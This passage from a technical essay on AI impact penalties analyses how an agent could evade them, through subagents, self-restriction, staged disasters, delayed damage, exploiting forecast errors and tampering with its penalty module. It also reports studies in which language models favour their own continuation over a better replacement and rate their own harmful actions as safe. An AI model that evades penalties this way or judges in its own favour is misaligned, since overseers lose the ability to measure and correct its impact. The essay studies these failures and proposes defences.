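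That still leaves a gap in the penalty on power. If the agent itself walks past the red button, its attainable utility rises, because it could step aside and press the button. If the subagent walks past, the agent's attainable utility depends only on the agent's own distance from the button, since the subagent's program will never take it onto the button. Armstrong compares the subagent to a boulder rolling past. Momentum keeps the boulder off the button and the program keeps the subagent off it, so it is hard to define what either "could" have done, and a rule against being able to press the button becomes a weaker rule against pressing it.

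The agent has to give up some control to benefit. If the subagent would obey an order to go south, the agent could have the button pressed in one turn, and its attainable utility would rise after all.

Penalties on losses hold up better than penalties on gains. In one version of the gridworld, the agent must give its own legs to the subagent, so it can no longer reach the red button and is penalized for losing that ability. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, so the argument has little effect on it, while AUP loses much of its protection against gains in power. Naiff and Goel note, however, that a sufficiently powerful agent can do a great deal of damage and still keep every state reachable. They also point out that the agent doesn't have to build anything, since it could persuade a human to do the work.

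Penalising changes in the world instead of changes in the agent's abilities can prevent the agent from using a subagent to avoid a power penalty. According to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a subagent doesn't help the agent avoid a penalty on Armstrong and Levinstein's long list of variables if the designer uses an inaction baseline. A variable such as the air pressure in Dhaka has the same value whether the agent or the subagent changes it. However, if the baseline is stepwise and there are no rollouts, the agent can use a subagent to avoid this penalty too.

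In the discussion under that essay, one reader defends rollouts by arguing that the agent can avoid the penalty only for subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary goals, which the designer chooses. One of those goals could reward reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed. If the agent stood still in an otherwise static world, it would never earn that reward, but a working subagent would, so building one would incur a penalty.

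Armstrong replies that this requires a general definition of a subagent, which he suspects is impossible. The reader disagrees, since the designer only has to recognize the starting state. Armstrong's other reply, which is harder to answer, is that to deter the agent, the penalty for building a subagent has to exceed the penalty for doing the task in some safer way. Once the subagent exists, the agent incurs no further penalty, and an intelligent subagent can adjust the auxiliary values more finely than any crude action could. Building one may therefore be the lowest-penalty way to get anything done. The reader concedes that an agent driving on a winding road would gain from building a subagent, because it would no longer incur a penalty for each turn of the wheel.

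### Restricting its own options

The agent can arrange its baseline without a second machine. AUP penalties depend on what the agent could do later, so the agent can lower them by limiting its own future abilities.

Armstrong gives an example with the same two buttons. The robot starts 7 steps from the red button and 8 from the blue one. The direct route to the blue button passes within 3 steps of the red button and then leads away from it. If the auxiliary reward is $p$, the penalties add up to $p(\gamma^3-\gamma^7)$ as the robot approaches the red button, and to the same amount as it moves away.

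Now suppose that the robot can disable its ability to move south for the next 40 turns, and that it needs to go south to reach the red button. Disabling this ability has a penalty of $p(\gamma^7-\gamma^{43})$, because the robot could then press the red button no sooner than three turns after the block ends. But once it has done this, it could press the red button equally soon whether it walks or stands still, so the walk to the blue button has no penalty.

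With $\gamma = 0.8$, $p = 1$ and a task reward of 3 for the blue button, the totals are:

| Plan | Discounted task reward | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk directly | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Block south, then walk directly | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Without the block, the robot stays where it is, and with it, the robot walks past the red button. The physical route is the same in both direct plans. People usually restrict their own options to resist a later temptation. The robot would never have pressed the red button, but it removes that option because the option appears in the calculation of its penalty.

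Armstrong calls this dynamic inconsistency, meaning that the agent has a reason to constrain its own future choices. The effect occurs with the inaction baseline as well as the stepwise one. There, the idle robot stays 7 steps from the red button, so the real robot gains by making sure it can never reach the button in fewer than 7 turns.

Rohin Shah, of the Alignment Newsletter, replies that AUP gives a Markovian reward, one that depends only on the current state and action, and that agents with such rewards are normally consistent. This result does not apply to the example because the block lies outside the formal environment but changes the penalty. If the designer includes the block in the environment, the description of each state must record whether the robot can move south. The agent is then consistent in the technical sense, but it prefers states in which the block is on, and its reward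 depends on a detail nobody wanted it to depend on.

Armstrong reaches much the same view in a later analysis. He traces the problem to the search for the agent's best policy inside the definition of attainable utility, not to the stepwise baseline restarting at every step. A penalty without this search would give the agent no reason to shrink its list of actions. But a designer can describe "the robot has no south action" equally well as "the robot is in a state where going south does nothing", so formal consistency doesn't stop the behavior. Both sides accept that the incentive exists, which matters more than what the behavior is called.

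Another reader thinks the incentive is sometimes welcome. An agent that has to become more capable to finish its task might give up general abilities and gain only a narrow one, which is roughly what a penalty on power should encourage. That is a fair point if the restriction is real and permanent, but a restriction that lasts 40 turns, or that a subagent can ignore, lowers the penalty without making the agent safer.

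### Making inaction disastrous

An agent can also manipulate its baseline by changing what would happen if it did nothing. Under the stepwise baseline, it can cause damage without penalty when doing nothing would be disastrous. Lindner and colleagues point out that the inaction baseline has the same flaw if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. An agent that escapes penalties this way has a reason to create such situations, for example by choosing a winding road when a straight one is available.

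Rollouts increase the penalty for doing this, but an agent can reduce it by delaying the damage. In the earlier rollout example with $\gamma = 0.9$, smashing a vase on its shelf has a penalty of 1, whereas putting it on a belt that drops it after twenty steps has a penalty of only about 0.12. The robot then takes no-ops, which carry no penalty, until the vase falls and breaks. If the belt took fifty steps to drop the vase, the penalty would be about 0.005.

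This plan works only if the robot waits before smashing the vase. If it smashes the vase one step after putting it on the twenty-step belt, the baseline still contains an intact vase for most of the future that counts, so the second penalty is about 0.86 and the two penalties add up to nearly 1. Without rollouts, the robot could put the vase at the end of the belt and smash it a moment later with almost no penalty.

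Arranging for inaction to lead to disaster helps an agent that is trying to cause damage, but not one that is trying to keep power. If a robot sets a timer that will shut it down, AUP then penalizes it heavily for staying on. A power-seeking agent does better by arranging for inaction to leave it powerful. The model-free agent in the 2019 off-switch test came close to this when it disabled the switch early, because from then on it ran forever in its own baseline. It found that plan through ordinary reward maximization, so this is the closest to an observed case of an arranged baseline.

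The inaction baseline leaves much less room for such plans, because it is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. However, it also brings back offsetting. As a compromise for tasks that reward the agent only at a few moments, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns task reward. Between rewards, the agent can't shift the baseline by setting something in motion. Vika would still compare rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode, because otherwise an agent could set up a disaster just before collecting its reward.

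### The plan with the luckiest error

False forecasts can also favour an agent that does not try to cause them. An agent chooses between plans partly by their estimated penalties, so it tends to choose plans whose penalties it has underestimated. Suppose ten plans have the same true penalty and the agent estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error of mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The lowest of the ten estimates is then too low by about $1.54\,\sigma$ on average. With a hundred plans, the lowest estimate is too low by about $2.51\,\sigma$ on average.

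Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it for costs from Jensen's inequality. Applied to estimated penalties $\hat c_k$ for plans $k$, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_k \hat c_k\big] \;\le\; \min_k \mathbb{E}\big[\hat c_k\big].$$

If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side is the lowest true penalty, so the lowest estimated penalty is, on average, below the true penalty of any plan.

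*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces the effect through research on auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize, and on managers' decisions. It warns that a search can exploit errors even in a model that is highly accurate on its training data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case with a model that is accurate, calibrated and trained on randomized data. If the best treatment is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the model recommends 1 and predicts 95% of the best possible outcome, but the true outcome is zero. The search has moved to the one region where the model fails badly, and a planner that searches for low penalties can also end up where its model fails.

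An underestimated penalty doesn't always lead to a worse choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the gap between the chosen option's estimated and true values from the gap between that estimate and the true value of the best option. Suppose the chosen plan has an estimated penalty of 2 and a true penalty of 3, while the best available plan has a true penalty of 2.5. The first gap is 1 and the second is 0.5. If all ten plans are equally harmful, the agent loses nothing by picking the one whose penalty is most underestimated.

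The errors do damage because the agent compares each plan with doing nothing, whose penalty is always exactly zero. Suppose a harmful plan offers a task reward of $2\sigma$ and has a true penalty of $3\sigma$. With correct estimates, the agent rejects it. With one noisy estimate, the agent accepts it whenever the error is below $-\sigma$, which happens about 16% of the time. More thorough planning weakens the penalty further, because an agent that can choose from ten variants with independent errors will find at least one acceptable variant about 82% of the time.

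Within a single state, however, the errors are not all independent, because the agent compares every action with the same forecast of the no-op. An error in that forecast favors whichever action makes the world match the mistaken baseline. For example, an agent that overestimates the power it would have if it did nothing tends to choose actions that raise its power to the forecast level.

An agent that can choose among paths will favour those where errors in its no-op forecast lower the penalty. Suppose a robot could smash a machine in any of ten rooms, and doing so would lower its attainable utility from 10 to 4 in each. The correct penalty is 6 everywhere. If the forecast for idling has an independent error of standard deviation 1 in each room, the robot gets the lowest penalty in the room where it most underestimates the utility idling would leave it. The average penalty there is 4.46.

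When an agent compares noisy penalty estimates, some selection for errors in its favour is unavoidable. This effect is weak if the plans' true penalties differ by much more than the errors, or if the plans share most of their errors. None of the impact-penalty experiments described earlier measured the size of the effect.

### When training reaches the predictor

A neural network learns by gradient descent, which adjusts its parameters to lower a number called the loss. If a designer puts the impact penalty into the loss and lets the gradient reach the predictor, training can lower the penalty either by making the policy less harmful or by making the two forecasts more alike.

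A small example shows how strong the second effect can be. Let $Q_a$ and $Q_\varnothing$ be the true values for an action and the no-op, $q_a$ and $q_\varnothing$ the network's forecasts, and $w_a$ and $w_\varnothing$ the shares of training data that come from each. The loss is

$$\frac{w_a}{2}(q_a-Q_a)^2 + \frac{w_\varnothing}{2}(q_\varnothing-Q_\varnothing)^2 + \lambda\,|q_a-q_\varnothing|.$$

The first two terms reward accuracy and the last is the penalty. Minimizing the sum gives a forecast difference of

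$$\max\left\{0,\; |Q_a-Q_\varnothing| - \lambda\left(\frac{1}{w_a}+\frac{1}{w_\varnothing}\right)\right\}.$$

Suppose the true values are 14 for the action and 10 for the no-op, and $\lambda = 0.02$. If half the data comes from no-ops, the predicted difference is 3.92, close to the correct 4. If only 1% does, the predicted difference is 1.98. The forecast for the action hardly changes, but the forecast for the no-op rises from 10 to 12 because so little data constrains it. With the same 1% and $\lambda = 0.04$, the difference vanishes and the action looks harmless, although the agent behaves the same way in all three cases.

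This process doesn't require an intention to deceive, since gradient descent reduces whatever loss it is given. It hasn't appeared in the experiments on impact penalties. In the gridworld experiments, the penalty was a plain number in the reward, so no gradient flowed through it, and the SafeLife agent's value network was frozen. The danger is greatest when a designer trains the policy, the world model and the penalty together on one loss.

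Blocking the gradient doesn't remove every incentive, because the policy still determines the predictor's training data. If the predictor overestimates the power an idle agent would have, a few idle steps would correct it and raise the penalty for later gains in power. Reinforcement over many episodes could then favor a policy that avoids those idle steps and so leaves the error uncorrected.

### What language models say about their own actions

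A language-model agent can state what it expects to happen if it acts and if it does nothing. No study described here tests such predictions inside an impact penalty, but three from 2026 test closely related judgments, and all three found errors that favor the model making the judgments.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether to replace a deployed AI system with a slightly better candidate. In each of the 1,000 scenarios, the candidate's listed benchmark scores were up to 5 percentage points higher on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the deployed system and once as the candidate. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the deployed system when it was that system, and replacing it when it was the candidate.

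Thirteen of the 23 models had rates above 40%. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 without reasoning. In the deployed role, biased models often invented switching costs and operational risks that the scenario didn't mention, but in the candidate role, they dismissed the same costs as negligible. The reversals were most common when the candidate was less than 2 points better, where the right answer was open to argument.

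Leaving the old system in place is the inaction option here, so these models changed their forecast of the drawbacks of acting to suit their role. More reasoning reduced the rate of inconsistency, which fell from 69.8% to 37.9% for the open model gpt-oss-20b between its low and high reasoning settings. But the prompts told each model which system it was, and a model may argue for its assigned side as a debater would. Self-preservation is therefore only one possible explanation for the inconsistency.

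In the second study, *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the risk or correctness of actions such as code changes and emails. The researchers presented the same action either in a fresh conversation as material from the user or as the model's own previous output. The models tended to rate the action as safer and more correct when it was their own output, and in one setting they were five times as likely to approve insecure code.

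The bias was strongest for bad actions, which a penalty is meant to deter. In a fresh conversation, the model rated a working piece of code above a broken one 99% of the time, but this fell to between 89% and 92% when it had just written the code itself. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, and at 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. If a penalty were calculated by subtracting the risk of inaction from such ratings, it would fall from about 9 to 0.

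Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on the bias, which depended on the code's position in the conversation. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce it. Khullar and colleagues stress that these models were very unlikely to be scheming, so a self-serving judgment is poor evidence of an intention to deceive. Overman and Bayati's design avoids this bias by having separate overseers score the agent's actions.

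In *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), twelve models predicted how often they would do things like give in to pressure, misuse a tool or lie. Their predictions were almost unrelated to their measured behavior, with a correlation of 0.04 across situations. Seeing the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. Predictions were no worse, at 0.28, when models saw the questions but were asked about "capable AI agents in general", so the models showed no special knowledge of themselves. Frontier models were not detectably better at predicting their own behavior.

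Models also erred in their own favor, predicting rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. This bias matters most when a rollout follows the agent's own policy, because an overly favorable prediction of its later behavior makes the branch with the action look safer than it is. A rollout of no-ops doesn't require the agent to predict its own behavior.

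### Changing the module that calculates the penalty

An agent could also produce a favorable forecast on purpose, by stating one it doesn't believe or by altering the part of itself that makes the forecast. This does require something like an intention to deceive, and none of the studies above observed it. Armstrong and Levinstein warned in 2015 that an AI might modify the probability module it uses to calculate the penalty.

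They argue that an AI committed to low impact should want its future versions to share the commitment, which is one reason to worry less. Suppose the AI considers replacing its module with one that always reports no impact, and then seizing a factory. If it judges this plan with its present module, the predicted world differs greatly from the one in which the AI stayed off, so the penalty is large and it rejects the plan.

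The argument fails if the designer defines the penalty as whatever number a particular piece of hardware will produce. The AI can then lower its future penalties by tampering with the hardware, and its present module will correctly predict this. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want an abstract definition of the module that doesn't refer to a piece of hardware. They admit this may be hard. For example, if the module depends on earlier processing of its inputs, the AI could change the penalty by changing that processing, without touching the module.

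Naiff and Goel compare the problem to reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the source of its reward. They think the incentive to tamper with a world model is even greater, because tampering helps the agent achieve its goals in the real world as well as obtain a good signal. But an agent that corrupts its whole world model can no longer plan well, so it would do better to corrupt only a copy used for the penalty, or only the predictions about no-ops, which it seldom needs for its task.

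Armstrong and Levinstein also have a more general worry about their penalty. It depends on the AI's own probabilities, so it is not a utility function, and they expect an agent whose goal is not a utility function to change that goal if it can. They leave open what the goal would become.

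## Testing and correcting the predicted baseline

After an agent acts, it can compare its forecast for that action with what happened. It can check a forecast of inaction this way only after doing nothing, which a working agent seldom does. Comparing the inaction forecast with what happened after the agent acted is no substitute, because the two would differ even if the forecast were perfect.

Suppose a warehouse robot forecasts that 10 boxes would be waiting at noon if it stood still all morning. The true number would be 20. The robot instead moves 10 boxes and finds 10 waiting at noon. Its forecast for an idle morning matches that count but is still wrong by 10.

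Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, discuss the same problem in epidemiology. Researchers project how many people would fall ill if, say, half the population got a vaccine, and then the real vaccination rate turns out to be something else. Let $x$ be the scenario in the projection, $x^*$ the one that occurred, $\hat y$ the model's projection and $y$ the true outcome. The gap between projection and observation has two parts:

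$$\hat y(x) - y(x^*) = \underbrace{\big[\hat y(x) - y(x)\big]}_{\text{model error}} + \underbrace{\big[y(x) - y(x^*)\big]}_{\text{different scenario}}.$$

For the robot, the first part is −10 and the second is +10. Howerton and Lessler also warn against judging a model by its error in the scenario that occurred, because two models can have the same error in that scenario and very different errors in others. So a robot's accurate forecasts for days when it works are only weak evidence that its forecasts for idle days are accurate.

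### Estimating the error from ordinary records

Howerton and Lessler compare three ways to estimate the model error in a scenario that never happened.

The simplest approach is to score only projections whose scenario nearly happened. For the robot, this means treating days when it hardly worked as idle days. The designer has to decide how much work an idle day can include. If days with two hours of work qualify, the boxes the robot moved in those hours count as forecasting error, but allowing no work at all may leave no days to score.

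Another way is to rerun the model with the actual conditions and measure how its error varies with them. Suppose the robot's model is off by 1 box on days when the robot works 90% of the time and by 3 boxes on days when it works 70% of the time. A straight line through these points gives an error of 10 boxes for a fully idle day.

The remaining approach estimates the missing outcome instead of the error. The designer collects records from many warehouses and fits a curve that relates the number of boxes waiting at noon to the hours the robot worked, adjusting for differences in orders and staff. If the curve gives 20 boxes for zero hours, a forecast of 10 is 10 too low.

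Howerton and Lessler tested all three methods on simulated outbreaks in 50 locations, where they could calculate the truth. The models projected the number of infections at 30% and 50% vaccination, and the actual rate in each location was between the two. Scoring only the nearest scenario was systematically biased, and sometimes showed almost no error for a bad projection because the two parts of the gap cancelled. Fitting the errors gave a distribution that did not differ significantly from the true one in 14 of 20 comparisons, and estimating the outcomes did so in 10 of 20. Estimating the outcomes also required knowing how contagious the disease was in each location.

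Howerton and Lessler still prefer to estimate outcomes in most cases, because doing so lets researchers use established methods from causal inference. Fitting the errors requires someone to rerun the model without using anything learned since the original projection, and that person may have an incentive to cheat. A designer could address this by saving a copy of the agent's model every morning and rerunning that copy.

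The test setup was favorable. The fitted curves used the true contagiousness, the outcomes contained no measurement error, and the models had nearly the right structure. The scenarios also lay at the edges of the observed range, but a robot that always works between 70% and 100% of the day has no records anywhere near zero. If a manager reassigns its work once it has been idle for half a day, the straight line will not capture this change. Both curve-fitting methods also assume that the conditions are unrelated to the model's error, which is false for an agent that pauses only where pausing is safe.

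A curve good enough to test the agent's forecast could replace that forecast as the baseline. But such curves suit totals, such as the number of boxes at noon, and would be useless for tracking every vase in a building.

### Idling the agent at random

A designer can also create the missing data. At random moments, a device outside the agent's control replaces the agent's chosen action with a no-op and records what follows. The agent has to commit to its forecast before it learns whether it will pause. The pauses test the forecasts and give the agent data for improving them.

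In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues explain why the randomness matters. They study a manager who asks experts to forecast the result of each possible action and then picks an action. Suppose the current forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert who believes A's chance is 70%, and agrees with the forecast for B, can earn a reward only for improving A's forecast, and only if the manager hires A. The expert therefore gains by giving B a falsely low forecast so that the manager hires A.

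The remedy is to give every action some chance of happening and to divide the score by that chance:

$$S_a = \frac{1}{p_a}\, s(\text{forecast for } a,\ \text{outcome}).$$

Here $p_a$ is the probability of action $a$, and $s$ is an ordinary scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts. If the device idles the agent once in 100 steps, the score for an inaction forecast is multiplied by 100 when the agent is idled, so on average it counts as much as the score for any other forecast. Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can guarantee honest forecasts if some action has zero probability. They also show that the manager's worst possible loss grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero.

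This remedy assumes that experts care only about their scores. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) notes that experts often have a stake in the decision too, and designs scoring rules for them. An agent that forecasts its own baseline has such a stake. If a false forecast reduces its penalty by 0.5 points on 99 steps out of 100, it must lower the agent's score on the remaining step by at least 49.5 points to cancel the gain.

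In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) avoid randomization by scoring experts against a separate signal that the decision-maker holds. Similarly, an independent evaluator's information could help grade the agent without pausing it, provided the evaluator and the agent don't share the same blind spots.

### How many pauses a test needs

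Health researchers already run experiments of this kind, which they call micro-randomized trials. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Russell et al., 2020) describes one for HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking. Five times a day for 42 days, or at 210 decision points per person, the app sent a suggestion with probability 0.6, and a wristband counted the person's steps over the next half hour. *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth* (Liao, Klasnja et al., 2015) shows how to calculate how many participants such a trial needs.

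For the robot, a simpler calculation gives the scale. Suppose it forecasts how many boxes would be waiting after a half-hour pause, and that its errors have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 boxes, mostly because orders arrive irregularly. The designer wants to detect an average bias $b$ of 2 boxes, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of pauses needed is about

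$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{b^2} = 7.84 \times \frac{100}{4} = 196.$$

With five decision points a day, the test takes this long:

| Chance of a pause | One robot | Twenty robots |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78 days | 4 days |
| 10% | 392 days | 20 days |
| 1% | 3,920 days | 196 days |

Detecting a bias of 1 box would take four times as long. Pauses on the same day will probably have related errors, so even more pauses would be needed.

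A forecast that is 5 boxes too high every morning and 5 too low every afternoon passes this test because its average error is zero, but it makes the penalty wrong all day. The designer can test mornings and afternoons separately, with about 196 pauses for each. The test still checks only averages, so it can't show whether the robot would have been lucky on a particular day.

Some situations are too dangerous to test. HeartSteps sent no suggestions to people who might be driving, so the trial measured the effect of suggestions only at times when sending one was appropriate. Likewise, a designer would not test inaction in a self-driving car on a bend. That leaves no data for checking the agent's forecast in the very cases where a predicted disaster excuses the damage the agent does.

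### Short pauses and long absences

Qian and colleagues measure the effect of an excursion, their term for a brief departure from a schedule that otherwise continues. Pausing a robot at random for half an hour is also an excursion. The pause shows what happens when everyone expects the robot back, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if the robot were gone for a month.

Random pauses rarely occur in long runs, so the designer has to randomize whole days or weeks to learn about longer absences. Each idle week is a single observation, so collecting 196 of them would require the agent to be idle for nearly four years in total.

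Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT shows how the length of an absence can matter. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes an earlier study that compared software developers' output in the four days before and after the ban began and found no significant overall effect. *Beyond Code* itself covers sixteen weeks, because a short window can miss lasting effects. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that users could easily get around the ban with VPN tools, which hide a computer's location, and that doing so disrupted their work. Even a complete four-week ban wouldn't show how Italian developers would work if ChatGPT had never existed, which is the comparison a baseline without the AI requires.

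### The oracle whose answer nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses random erasure to get forecasts of a world that the forecaster hasn't influenced. An oracle here is an AI that can only answer questions, but its answers can still affect the world. For instance, predicting that a company will do well can attract investors to it.

In their design, chance decides whether anyone reads the answer. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally an erasure event $E$ occurs. Then nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true value $F$ and scores the answer $o$ against it. The reward is

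$$R = I_E\, S(F,o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. With a scoring rule such as $S = -(F-o)^2$, the best answer is the expected value of $F$ given an erasure. The oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers, because whenever it has readers it has no reward to gain.

In one experiment, a small neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Without a published prediction, the companies earned between 0 and 25. With one, a company earned 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have earned 6 and had a prediction of 6 earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased instead of published, but not when they were published, because publication changed the profits. It was still correctly predicting what the companies would have earned without publication, so grading it on profits after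 publication would have marked a perfect counterfactual forecast as wrong.

Unlike this oracle, a penalized agent benefits from its forecast on steps when nobody pauses it. To copy the oracle's protection, a designer would have to use a separate system to forecast and reward that system only after pauses.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give two warnings that also apply to idle robots. First, an oracle's answers are only as good as the scoring after erasures, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if someone actually tests the treatment when the answer is erased. Second, users should not put the same question to another oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might expect this and describe a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Likewise, if a warehouse switches on a spare robot during every random pause, the forecasts will come to describe a warehouse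 with a spare robot.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning. Users then lose no answers, but there are no real erasures whose outcomes could be used to check the forecasts.

### Learning one's own effects by doing nothing

Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, train agents to separate the changes they cause from those that would have happened anyway. The distinction comes from biology. Your hand can feel the same movement whether you shake a branch or the wind does, but you cause the feeling only when you do the shaking.

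Their network $f(x,a)$ predicts how the agent's observation $x$ will change after action $a$. The prediction for the no-op, $f(x,\varnothing)$, is the external change, and the agent's own effect is

$$f(x,a) - f(x,\varnothing).$$

This is a stepwise inaction baseline, although Wilkins and Stathis don't use it to penalize anything. They tried it in three environments:

- In Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart to balance a pole. It correctly attributed the effect of gravity to the environment. An earlier walking robot, which had learned on flat ground, had absorbed gravity into its model of its own movements.
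- In the video game Freeway, a chicken crosses a road. The network separated the chicken's movement from that of the cars.
- In a 3D scene, the agent turns its view while standing on a platform that also turns. When the two rotations cancelled, so that the image barely changed, the network still recovered both. Wilkins and Stathis had colored the platform to show which way it would turn next, which made the external change easier to predict.

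The training procedure adds the two estimated effects and compares the sum with the change that occurred. The sum, $f(x,a) - f(x,\varnothing) + f(x,\varnothing)$, simplifies to $f(x,a)$, so the no-op prediction cancels unless the agent took a no-op. The network therefore learns about inaction only from real no-ops and has to extrapolate everywhere else. Each of these environments has three actions, so an agent that acts at random gets a third of its data from no-ops. A trained agent in a warehouse would get far less no-op data, and adding random pauses would be one way to collect more.

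The method also covers only one step. Wilkins and Stathis suggest following the action with several no-ops to capture delayed effects, as an inaction rollout does, but leave this to future work.

### Baselines that need less prediction

A designer can avoid some of these tests by choosing a baseline that requires less forecasting, though each choice brings back an older problem.

Using a recorded starting state as the baseline removes only one of the two layers of error, since an AUP agent must still estimate what it could achieve from that state. It also brings back the incentive to interfere with changes the agent didn't cause. A recorded baseline is therefore a good choice where little changes without the agent, as in a closed office at night, but a bad one where much does, as in a kitchen at lunchtime.

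The designer can also record the last state in which the agent earned a task reward. Fewer outside changes will have accumulated since then than since the starting state, so interference is a smaller problem but doesn't go away. Vika's restarted inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere but again needs a forecast, though a much shorter one. At the earlier error rate of 2% per step, the predicted and true idle worlds still overlap by at least two-thirds after 20 steps. If the task gives a reward at almost every step, the baseline restarts just as often and becomes much like the stepwise one, which also needs rollouts.

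A simple fixed default policy, such as keeping a car in its lane at a moderate speed, is easier to test than a no-op because the designer can switch to it at random moments without causing a crash. It also removes the false excuse that the car would have crashed anyway. But writing and predicting the policy takes extra work, and the agent isn't penalized for harm that the policy would also have caused, such as splashing a cyclist while staying in the lane.

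### Simulating both branches with the same random draws

An agent with a simulator can keep the inaction baseline and remove one source of noise by using the same random numbers in both branches. For two simulated outcomes $X$ and $Y$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y) = \operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Y) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y),$$

so the more the two branches vary together, the less noise remains in their difference.

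*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains that starting both simulations from the same random seed is usually not enough, because most programs take their random numbers from a single list, in order. Suppose the simulator uses one number to decide whether a moving robot's wheels slip and the next to decide the caretaker's coin toss from the earlier example. If the robot stands still, there is no slip to decide, so the coin toss uses the first number instead of the second. The two branches can then have different tosses, and a harmless walk across the hall again has an average penalty of 0.5.

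Their remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "the caretaker's coin on Tuesday". The coin then gets the same number whatever else happens. They also describe a check. If an intervention changes only how many random numbers the program uses, like a placebo vaccine in a simulated epidemic, any difference between the branches is due to a fault. A designer could give the agent a placebo action and confirm that the penalty for it is exactly zero, although passing the check doesn't prove that all the numbers match.

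Someone still has to decide which events count as the same in both branches. Buffalo and colleagues imagine a patient who meets one health worker in one branch and a different worker in the other. The random number for infection could be tied to the appointment, and so stay the same, or to the pair of people, and so change. Both choices are coherent, but they suit different questions, so no program can choose between them automatically.

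*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) compares simulations with matched random numbers to ordinary simulations that share only a seed. In a model of a program to prevent maternal deaths, matching cut the number of runs needed for a given precision 38-fold when the program reached 10% of births, but only 3-fold when it reached 90%. Matching helps most when the true difference is small, so it suits an impact penalty well, because noise most distorts the penalties for nearly harmless actions.

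The benefit of matching fades over time. In a model of HIV prevention, matching cut the number of runs needed to estimate the infections prevented by a factor of 24 after five years, 2.3 after twenty and 1.4 after fifty. The benefit shrank because the program's effects eventually reached almost everyone. An agent that simulates a long absence will have the same decline in benefit and will also face the problem of chaos again.

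Matched draws remove random differences between the branches but not errors in the model that simulates them. If a real manager would reassign an idle robot's work but the simulated manager never does, the simulation will be wrong even though both branches use the same draws. A designer with several different models could cautiously apply the largest penalty that any of them produces, but this would also make the agent more reluctant to do harmless work.
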